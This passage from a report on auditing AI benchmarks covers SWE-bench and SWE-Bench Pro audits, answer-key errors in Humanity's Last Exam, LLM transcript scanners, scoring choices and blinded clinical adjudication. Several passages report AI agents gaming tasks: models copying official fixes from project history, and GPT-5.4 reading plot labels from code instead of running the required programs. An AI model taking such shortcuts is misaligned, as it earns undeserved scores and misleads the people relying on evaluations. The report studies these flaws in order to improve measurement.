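Code reviewers do not always agree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted. This time, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

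Not every rejected fix was a false accept. Maintainers rejected some fixes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a problem, and a poorly written fix can still do that. The 24 points therefore measure how far the tests fall short of a maintainer's standard. The share of passes that were undeserved by the benchmark's own standard is probably smaller. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

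METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each fix, although it acknowledges that they may have recognised an AI's style or remembered an old human fix. It told them that the code had passed automated tests because the maintainers could not run their usual checks on such old versions of the software, and this may have made them more trusting. The maintainers often saw several fixes for the same problem, so METR checked whether they grew stricter or more lenient as they went, and found no sign of either. METR used the same procedure for all five models.

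This audit was also one-sided. In its main analysis, METR counted all code that failed the tests as bad. METR justifies this with the engineers' original screening and a small check in which maintainers reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 tasks and found valid code for only one task. But METR did not choose the 31 fixes at random, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks are another reason to doubt that the tests so rarely fail valid code. However, METR's results barely changed when it recalculated them using the rate from this check.

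### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

This time OpenAI screened every task instead of starting from one model's failures. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the software, ran tests and wrote up their findings, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's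 final estimate was about 30%.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The agents' review gave this as the main issue for 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers' review for 9.4%. If AI agents overlook lenient tests more often than unfair ones, a benchmark corrected on their advice will produce scores that are too high.

The engineers had to judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they could see the AI filter's analysis. This simple form of blinding kept the filter's reasoning from influencing their first judgement. But they reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them. Either the filter was very accurate or the engineers were quick to find fault, and OpenAI could have found out which by mixing in some tasks that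 the filter had cleared. The audit may also have missed broken tasks among the 445 that the engineers did not review. OpenAI again published no corrected scores for any model.

Two months earlier, the startup Datacurve had checked the same benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten versions of AI models attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt had solved the problem. Measured against those judgments, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time.

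VentureBeat also puts the overall error rate at 32%. That fits only if the 8.5% and the 24% are both shares of all attempts and can be added together. On that reading, the automatic scores were about 15 points too low on average. Auditing only the failures would have reduced the error but left the scores 8.5 points too high.

The models behind this average differed greatly. SWE-Bench Pro gave agents each project's full history, including the official fix. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 looked up that fix and copied it in more than 12% of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. According to VentureBeat, copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. A reviewer who corrected only the failures would leave the copied passes uncorrected and so favour Anthropic's models over OpenAI's.

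Datacurve had a stake in the result because it makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. According to its automated judge, DeepSWE's own tests accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time and rejected right ones only 1.1% of the time. VentureBeat mentions no blinding. In Datacurve's favour, it chose the tasks at random, treated all ten models alike and looked at passes as well as failures. It also published DeepSWE's tasks, the agents' attempts and its evaluation software, so anyone can repeat the work. VentureBeat describes no rescoring of the models on SWE-Bench Pro.

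OpenAI counted faulty tasks and Datacurve counted wrong verdicts, so their similar figures of 30% and 32% don't confirm each other. A faulty task can still give the right verdict on many attempts.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong, which is a different problem from a software test being too strict or too lenient. Humanity's Last Exam, built by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts. Its makers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026).

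That filter kept the exam hard by selecting questions that models failed, but it also tended to keep questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 60% of the others. The filter removes 570 of the 950 sound questions but almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to nearly 12%.

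Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* describes a programme that paid outsiders for reporting serious errors and ended in March 2025. Scale AI separately removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve.

Many errors remained in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed some after testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. It used experts and AI to check the answers, and concluded that about 29% conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points to the original review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

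The exam's makers responded with their own check and put the error rate at 18%, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They attributed part of the difference to the rule for counting errors. They had found disagreement on 18% of a set of health questions, but would have found it on 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Specialists often disagree about complex medical questions, so neither rule is obviously right, and the choice between them changes the measured error rate.

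The most thorough revision is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen language models. The team put all 2,500 questions through the same process, regardless of how any model had scored. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then made the decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two independent groups of experts each proposed a correction, and the Alibaba experts chose between the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the remaining 689 and published them separately, with a note on the kind of expertise each would need.

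Only 27% of the exam came through unchanged, but this figure can't be compared with the earlier estimates of 18% and 29%. The 1,143 revisions corrected ambiguous wording, missing conditions and notation errors as well as wrong answers, and a question classed as "uncertain" isn't necessarily wrong.

The team tested eight models on both the original exam and the corrected one. The models' accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Because all eight were tested on both versions, the correction did not single out one model as it had on CORE-Bench. It may still have favoured AI models in general, because the experts who made the final decisions were not blinded to the models' answers. If an expert changed the key because of a model's confident answer, that model's score went up, whether or not the expert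 was right.

Zhai and colleagues cite a close link between models' confidence and errors in the questions and answers as evidence that their revisions were effective. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers used disagreement between the models and the answer key to help find errors. The result is more trustworthy because two separate groups of experts proposed each correction. It would be more trustworthy still if specialists who had seen neither the models' answers nor the old key checked a sample of the revised answers.

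The exam now exists in several versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a refined version, HLE-Diamond, among the nine tests in the company's index of model ability. The versions do not contain the same questions, so a model's score on one is not a correction of its score on another.

### What transcript scanners find and miss

Reading every pass as well as every failure takes a lot of time, and a single agent's transcript can be far too long for a person to read closely. Several of these teams therefore had language models read the transcripts first. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) examines how much such models miss. Mohl and colleagues built scanners, which are language models instructed to look for one kind of flaw in a transcript, and compared their verdicts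 with those of human reviewers.

The team looked for four flaws. False accepts can occur when the agent can see the answer or easily guess it. False rejects can occur when the task doesn't make clear what form the answer should take or when the agent's tools are broken. The team tuned the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and tested them on others. People reviewed 742 of the test transcripts. The table gives the share of flawed transcripts that each scanner caught.

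| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% |

These figures are rough because clear flaws were rare. The 74% for broken tools has a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. But the differences between rows are still large enough to matter. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the guessable answers but only a quarter of the unclear formats. A team that corrected whatever GPT-5.4 flagged would therefore remove many undeserved passes while leaving many undeserved failures, making its audit partly one-sided even if it scanned every transcript.

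The scanners also raised false alarms. Used alone, they flagged 3% to 16% of the transcripts that people considered sound. Because flaws are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. The study's figures imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's warnings about broken tools was correct. Many mistakes occurred because the scanners did not take the benchmark's purpose into account. On CORE-Bench, they reported missing software as a fault, although installing it is part of the task. On CVE-Bench, where agents try to break into websites, the scanners flagged almost every transcript because the agents were looking for information they were not supposed to have.

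A person would probably have missed some of the problems the scanners found. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4, the model under test, read the labels in the plotting program's code and never ran any of the three programs. On SWE-bench Verified, the scanners found models looking up the official fix in the project's history. Datacurve reported the same behavior on SWE-Bench Pro.

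A scanner can only find problems that appear in the transcript, and a transcript may look normal even if the answer key is wrong or the grading code has a bug. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest using scanners to decide which transcripts people should read first, and they don't regard a clean scan as proof that a benchmark is sound.

They also calculate what a scan that finds no flaws shows. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's transcripts are flawed and the scanner catches half of the flawed ones. Each transcript then has a 2.5% chance of producing a correct warning, and the chance that 120 transcripts produce none is 0.975 to the power of 120, or just under 5%. So if a scanner reads 120 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 5%. The number of transcripts needed depends on the assumed catch rate. A person who catches 80% of flaws would need to read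 only about 75, while a scanner that catches 25%, as GPT-5.4 did for unclear answer formats, would need to read about 240.

The catch rates may be too high because the reviewers of the test transcripts could see the scanners' verdicts while making their own. When a scanner reported nothing, a reviewer had less reason to search a long transcript closely, and any flaw they both missed would not count against the scanner.

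## How many defensible scores can one set of answers give?

The two error rates for the health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 18% and 25%, came from counting the same expert opinions under different rules. Scoring AI answers involves many such choices, and the people making them can often see which option produces the score they want. Psychologists ran into this problem earlier and have done much of the best work on it.

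### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a researcher who gives Democrats and Republicans a short maths test, with problems about either health care or the military. She expects Democrats to do better on health care and Republicans on the military. Her theory could explain the pattern appearing only among men, who might be more ideological, or only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. She must also decide where on a seven-point scale a person counts as a Democrat, and what to do with independents. She looks at her data, makes the choices that seem natural and runs one test, which finds a statistically significant effect.

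Gelman and Loken call this situation a garden of forking paths, where a researcher has many defensible choices and could have made different ones if the data had looked different. In their notation, the result is T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before she sees y. On the forking paths, φ depends on the data, so the result is T(y; φ(y)). When there is no real effect, a standard test finds one 5% of the time only if she would have run the same test on any data. This researcher had several ways of finding an effect, so her risk of a false alarm is higher.

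A researcher can also knowingly run many analyses and report only the best one, which is called fishing or p-hacking. The researcher in the example ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken regret having used "fishing" for both practices, because it sounds like an accusation of cheating and because people who ran only one analysis conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

Two psychology papers from 2013 show how easily defensible analyses can differ. One, about the colour of women's clothes, compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other, about how women vote, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both reported significant effects. Gelman and Loken point out that if the clothing researchers hadn't found an effect with their own comparison, they could have used the one from the voting paper and truthfully said that they were following the literature.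 Gelman and Loken don't accuse either team of bad faith.

A p-value describes what would happen with other data, so researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran. Gelman and Loken admit that this argument sounds paradoxical. They also ask why researchers who really had settled every detail beforehand did not preregister their analysis.

A team might loosen its rounding rule after a bad result on an AI benchmark when it would have kept the rule after a good one. It computes only one final score, and it could easily defend either decision. On average, though, it will publish higher scores than a team that applies the same rule whatever the results.

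### How far results can move

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much this kind of freedom matters. They generated 15,000 sets of random numbers, each representing an experiment with no real effect, and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses gave a significant result. With a single fixed analysis, the answer should be 5%. They then allowed the imaginary researcher some choices:

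- choosing between two outcome measures or their average: 9.5%
- adding ten more people to each group if the first result was not significant: 7.7%
- adjusting for gender, or for how gender interacted with the treatment: 11.7%
- dropping one of three experimental conditions, or keeping all three: 12.6%
- all four freedoms together: 60.7%

These figures assume a researcher who tries every option and reports any that gives a significant result. In the forking-paths case, a researcher runs only one analysis but chooses it after seeing the data. Her false-positive rate would be between 5% and 60.7%, depending on how well she guesses which option will work.

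Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.04. The song could not have caused this difference, because listening to music does not change when someone was born, yet the researchers had reported their data truthfully and used a legitimate analysis.

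Analysts can also reach different results when they have no reason to prefer one. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts, and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from odds 11% lower for dark-skinned players to odds nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of background variables, such as facts about the player or the match. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* adds that the analysts reviewed one another's methods before the final reports, and that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

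Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed the variation in results to the question, which was vague enough for teams to interpret in different ways. Once they defined exactly what they wanted to estimate, the results fell within a much narrower range. If they are right, some of the 29 teams answered different questions. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because "how good is this model at data analysis?" is no more precise than the question about red cards.

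### Six choices and 64 scores

Suppose a model has attempted 100 tasks, and its answers are on file. Before anyone can compute a score, somebody has to make at least six choices, each with two reasonable options:

| Choice | Stricter or more literal option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The answer must match every digit in the key | An answer within 1% is close enough |
| Format | A right answer in the wrong format fails | The grader extracts the answer and accepts it |
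| Refusals | A refusal counts as a failure | Refused tasks don't count towards the total |
| Timeouts | Running out of time counts as a failure | Timed-out tasks don't count towards the total |
| Broken tasks | They stay in, so that old scores remain comparable | They come out |
| Judge | A strict language model grades the written answers | A more lenient one grades them |

Six choices with two options each give 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of rules, and so 64 scores, though many will be equal. Say the strictest rules give 70, and each alternative adds one point. The most generous rules then give 76 for the same answers. Most of the 64 scores lie near the middle, with 20 at 73 and another 30 at 72 or 74. The effects of real choices don't add up so neatly. For example, a looser format rule can bring in more answers for the rounding rule to affect.

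A team that computes all 64 scores and publishes the highest will report 76. A team that computes only one score can still inflate it by looking at the answers before choosing its rules. Suppose it picks the option that helps its model three times out of four, because that option's advantages are easier to see when the team is looking at the rejected answers. Its published score will average 74.5, which is 1.5 points higher than the average of 73 for a team that tossed a coin at every choice.

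Applying the same rules to every model doesn't solve the problem, because models fail in different ways. Suppose models A and B each pass 70 of the 100 tasks, but A refuses four and B runs out of time on four. If refusals and timeouts all count as failures, the models tie at 70%. Leaving out only the refusals puts A ahead, 72.9% to 70%, and leaving out only the timeouts puts B ahead by the same margin. Leaving out both produces another tie, at 72.9%. A company that sold model A could leave out only the refusals, for every model, and announce a lead of almost three points.

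Gelman and Loken note that forking paths would not be a huge problem if real differences were large and measurements precise. A six-point range of defensible scores can't overturn a 30-point lead, but the best AI models are often only two or three points apart.

### The choice of judge

One point per choice is a modest assumption, at least for the choice of judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models mark the same 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answers provided. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. False accepts (wrong answers marked right) made up 97% of the errors by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

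Based on the error counts, Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge would make a score about 5.6 points too high, and GPT-5.6 Terra would make it about 0.8 points too low. So two judges that are each about 95% accurate give scores more than six points apart, a gap as wide as the whole range in the example above.

Most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors came from 47 answers, the ones on which the judges and prompts disagreed most. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that it may also have been lenient because another Google model had written the answers. They based most of their "true" verdicts on agreement among the judges, so the estimates of 5.6 and 0.8 are uncertain. But the gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the true verdicts, because it is the difference in how many answers each judge passed.

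The judges' instructions also affect the scores. With the shortest prompts, scores were on average about two points too high, and with the longest and most detailed prompts this error nearly vanished. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not notice the difference in scores.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found even larger differences when judges gave marks on a scale. In this preregistered study, 12 models graded the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most generous judge were 219 points apart. Their marks still tracked human marks about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation measures whether a judge ranks the essays as people do and is not affected by how harsh the judge is. Replacing a judge with a newer version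 from the same company moved the marks by up to 133 points. A benchmark team that regrades old answers with the latest version of its judge could therefore change every score even if the rubric stays the same.

These were students' essays, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI answers. But judge models also differ from people when scoring AI answers. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judge models were more lenient than human experts.

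Evaluators can measure how strict a judge is and adjust for it. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical model that estimates each grader's strictness while comparing the AI models, though they demonstrate it only on simulated data.

### Scores from different organisations

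Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark often differ. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 181 groups of results, different organisations had reported the same measurement of the same model on the same benchmark. The scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of these groups (51.9%).

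This doesn't mean that half of all AI scores are unreliable. The organisations usually ran the model themselves, so the differences reflect set-up changes and random variation as well as scoring choices. The same 5% threshold also applies to every benchmark, although a difference of that size can easily be chance on a benchmark with 50 tasks but not on one with 5,000. And the 181 groups are a small and perhaps unusual part of the collection, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party.

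That last figure may be the more worrying one. For nearly every score, readers have no second result to compare it with, and they usually can't reproduce the original. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length.

### Why AI evaluations are especially exposed

Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the risk of searching for a good result depends on how much time and money another attempt takes and how many defensible choices the researcher has. Experiments on people allow many choices, but each extra attempt is slow and expensive. Traditional AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and standard measures leave fewer choices. Experiments on how AI agents behave are cheap to rerun and allow many choices, so a researcher can try dozens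 of versions in an afternoon and publish only one.

Rescoring belongs in this last group, even on a traditional benchmark. Once a team starts correcting the key, the grader and the task list, the rules are no longer fixed. Trying another rounding rule on saved answers takes almost no effort.

To show how far results can move, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three kinds of system prompt, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used. The results ranged from below zero, meaning the anchor pushed estimates in the opposite direction, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models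 that behaved like people and present them as proof that the effect is robust.

Only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse answers already collected. The other choices change what the models were asked or which model answered, so rescoring alone would produce a smaller range.

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others say that publishing the code is enough, because anyone can then check the result. Vaccaro replies that published code lets people rerun the final version but doesn't let them see the versions the researcher abandoned.

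There is a little direct evidence of what AI researchers would do after a disappointing result. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a study in which six doctoral students in machine learning built models to predict depression in teenagers. The researchers asked what the students would have tried if their model had done worse than expected on the final test. Although the researchers had just explained preregistration to the students, three of the six described steps that could have made the result misleading if not fully reported, such as adjusting the model and running the same test again. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but the researchers could ask what people would have done with different data, which Gelman and Loken could only infer.

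### Reporting every defensible score

One remedy is to choose a single scoring rule before seeing any results. Another is a multiverse analysis, in which the evaluator reports the score under every defensible rule.

For the six-choice example, the evaluator would write down both options for each choice and apply all 64 sets of rules to every model's saved answers. A computer can do most of this in a few minutes, but both judges have to grade the written answers. The evaluator would then publish each model's lowest, middle and highest score and how often each model leads. Models A and B differed only in their refusals and timeouts, and the four combinations of rules for those cases give one lead for A, one for B and two ties, so A's three-point lead is not good evidence that A is the better model.

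The analysis also shows which choices matter. If 63 of the 64 scores are nearly the same, people have little to argue about. If the ranking depends entirely on how refusals are counted, they can debate that choice and ignore the other five.

A single rule is easier to use on a leaderboard, which has to rank the models. But somebody still has to pick the rule, and it may be a poor one. Researchers can also combine the two remedies. Vaccaro suggests that they preregister the whole multiverse, including how they will summarise it.

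The main weakness of a multiverse analysis is that someone must decide which rules are defensible. A company could leave out an inconvenient option, such as a stricter judge, and make its score look more certain than it is. A competitor could add a rule that no sensible evaluator would use, and make the same score look worthless.

Even an honest list of scores under different rules can mislead readers who count each rule as a vote. Suppose model A beats model B whenever the grader allows some rounding, and loses when it allows none. An evaluator who tests tolerances of zero, 1%, 2% and 5% will report that A wins under three of the four rules. If she had tested only zero and 1%, each model would have won once. The models are the same in both cases, so the 75% isn't the probability that A is better.

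Auspurg and Brüderl's criticism of the red-card study suggests that evaluators can shorten the list by stating precisely what the score should measure. If it should measure how often customers will get a usable answer, a refusal is a failure. If it should estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, counting them as failures understates the model's capability. Stating the purpose may therefore leave only one defensible way to score refusals.

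A narrow range of scores also doesn't show whether all the sets of rules share an error. If an agent copied 20 of its solutions and all 64 sets of rules accept them, every score will be too high, and the agreement between the scores will make them look trustworthy.

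## What does blinded adjudication achieve in clinical trials?

Even a team with settled scoring rules needs somebody to apply them to unclear cases. Clinical trials faced this problem long before AI benchmarks did. Doctors can usually agree that a patient has died, but they may disagree about the cause, or about whether chest pain and a slightly abnormal blood test amount to a heart attack.

Many large trials therefore pass such cases to an endpoint adjudication committee, a group of experts who rule on each case without knowing which treatment the patient received. An endpoint is an outcome that the trial counts, such as a stroke. According to *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, critics argue that committees are expensive and that the final results are no different from those based on the local doctors' judgement.

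### How a committee reaches a ruling

In 2011, the Duke Clinical Research Institute set up a committee to re-examine the deaths, heart attacks and strokes in RECORD, a completed trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure, which was more thorough than most but followed the usual steps.

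The committee worked under a written charter that set out who would judge the cases, what they would see and how they would decide. The members were doctors with experience of this kind of work. None came from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the trial's sponsor, or from the trial's original committee.

Each type of event had a written definition. Under RECORD's original rules, a heart attack counted only if the patient went to hospital, had raised blood levels of proteins released by damaged heart muscle, and had either typical symptoms or new changes on a heart tracing. At the FDA's request, the doctors also applied a newer definition that did not require a hospital stay.

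Duke's staff then searched broadly for possible cases. A computer program scanned the trial's database for signs of an event, such as certain terms in reports of side effects, and coordinators read the paper records for any it had missed. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that 1,474 suspected heart attacks went to the doctors, who confirmed only 137 under the original definition.

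Before the doctors saw a file, GSK removed the patient's identity, the assigned treatment and any mention of other drugs for lowering blood sugar, which could have revealed the treatment. Duke's coordinators then checked each file for any of these details that GSK had missed.

Two doctors judged each case independently, and if they agreed, their ruling was final. If they disagreed, at least three doctors discussed the case, reached a consensus and recorded their reasons. To check the process, a panel judged 100 randomly chosen heart attack and stroke cases again without seeing the earlier ruling, and found one major discrepancy. Among 25 deaths, it disagreed about the cause of two.

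Other trials vary these steps. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the two reviewers discuss each case, and the committee's chair decides if they can't agree. Discussion can correct a mistake, but it can also let one confident doctor sway the other. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) shows why reviewers' independence matters. If three reviewers each wrongly record an event for 10% of the patients who didn't have one, and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%.

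Removing the treatment's name doesn't always hide the treatment, either. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* is the plan for a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks. The trial's committee is formally blinded, but according to the plan, members can usually work out the patient's group from the medical record.

### Why the direction of the errors matters

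Suppose 40% of patients recover on a new drug and 20% on a placebo, a true difference of 20 percentage points. The assessors miss 5% of the recoveries and wrongly record a recovery for 5% of the patients who are still ill, whichever treatment they had. The drug's recorded recovery rate is then 41% and the placebo's is 23%, so the difference has shrunk to 18 points. If both error rates are 15%, it shrinks to 14 points. Kahan and colleagues give the general rule:

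measured difference = true difference × (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of non-events that the assessors record as events, and m is the share of events they miss. By the same rule, a true gap of ten points between two AI models shrank to seven in the earlier benchmark example. If the true difference is zero and the error rates are the same in both groups, the observed difference is also zero on average.

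Errors that differ between the groups can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 1,000 patients get a useless drug, another 1,000 get a placebo, and 100 people in each group have a heart attack. The hospital staff know who is taking the drug and believe in it. They record 95 of the heart attacks in the placebo group but only 80 in the drug group, because they explain away the other 20. The drug now appears to prevent about 16% of heart attacks.

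Blinding prevents the staff's beliefs from causing this kind of error, but a blinded assessor can still make careless errors, some of which can be harmful. In a trial meant to show that a drug is safe, for example, mistakenly recorded heart attacks spread evenly across both groups make a harmful drug look more like its comparator.

Equal error rates can do more damage on a benchmark than in a trial, because a trial mainly reports a comparison between groups, while a benchmark also publishes each model's own score.

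### Two verdicts on the same patients

Unblinded trials are common. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 258 trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. In 152 of them (59%), at least some of the people involved knew who was getting which treatment.

The most direct way to measure the resulting bias is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that did this. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's chest pain was.

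The team compared odds ratios, which here are the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. An odds ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. The team divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors', so a result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more favourably. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. An average bias of this size would turn a blinded odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, into 0.51.

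The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded assessors in both groups, but the difference was larger for patients on the new treatment (35% fewer) than for the comparison group (18% fewer).

Even so, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Assessors can therefore agree on most patients and still produce a bias large enough to matter.

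The same researchers found similar patterns for other kinds of outcome. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 16 trials in which assessors rated patients on a scale. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 68% (interval 14% to 230%). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites a further review, of trials that measured the time until an event, which found a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

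Individual trials vary widely around all these averages. In the 2012 review, the ratios for single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Of the 21 trials, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, and none used a fully objective outcome such as death from any cause. The average ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. This difference was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. The reviewers advise against using 0.64 to correct other trials, because some assessors are neutral and others strongly hope the treatment works.

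### Why other reviews found no difference

Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, seems to contradict these results. It covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients, in which a committee and hospital staff both judged the same subjective outcome. The staff's odds ratio divided by the committee's averaged 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

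But in 35 of the 47 trials, the hospital staff did not know who had received which treatment. The committee therefore had little of this bias to remove. The review reports the other trials separately, according to how the committee got its cases:

| Hospital staff | How the committee got its cases | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any method | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
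| Not blinded | Independently of the staff | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Not blinded | From the staff's reports | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The estimate of 0.76 is in the same direction as the findings of the reviews by Hróbjartsson's team, but it comes from two trials and could easily be due to chance. The differences between the three rows are statistically significant (p = 0.03), which suggests that the method of finding cases matters. Cochrane concludes that committees may be most useful when hospital staff know which treatment patients received and the risk of misjudging outcomes is high.

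Two stroke trials fit this explanation. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that a committee made no substantial difference in a 4,881-patient trial that hid the treatment well and trained its staff. In *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central assessors disagreed about the level of disability of 25.8% of patients, yet their estimates of the treatments' effects were similar. Disagreements bias these estimates only if they favour one group, which would explain why the bias was large in the 2012 review even though its median trial had slightly less disagreement.

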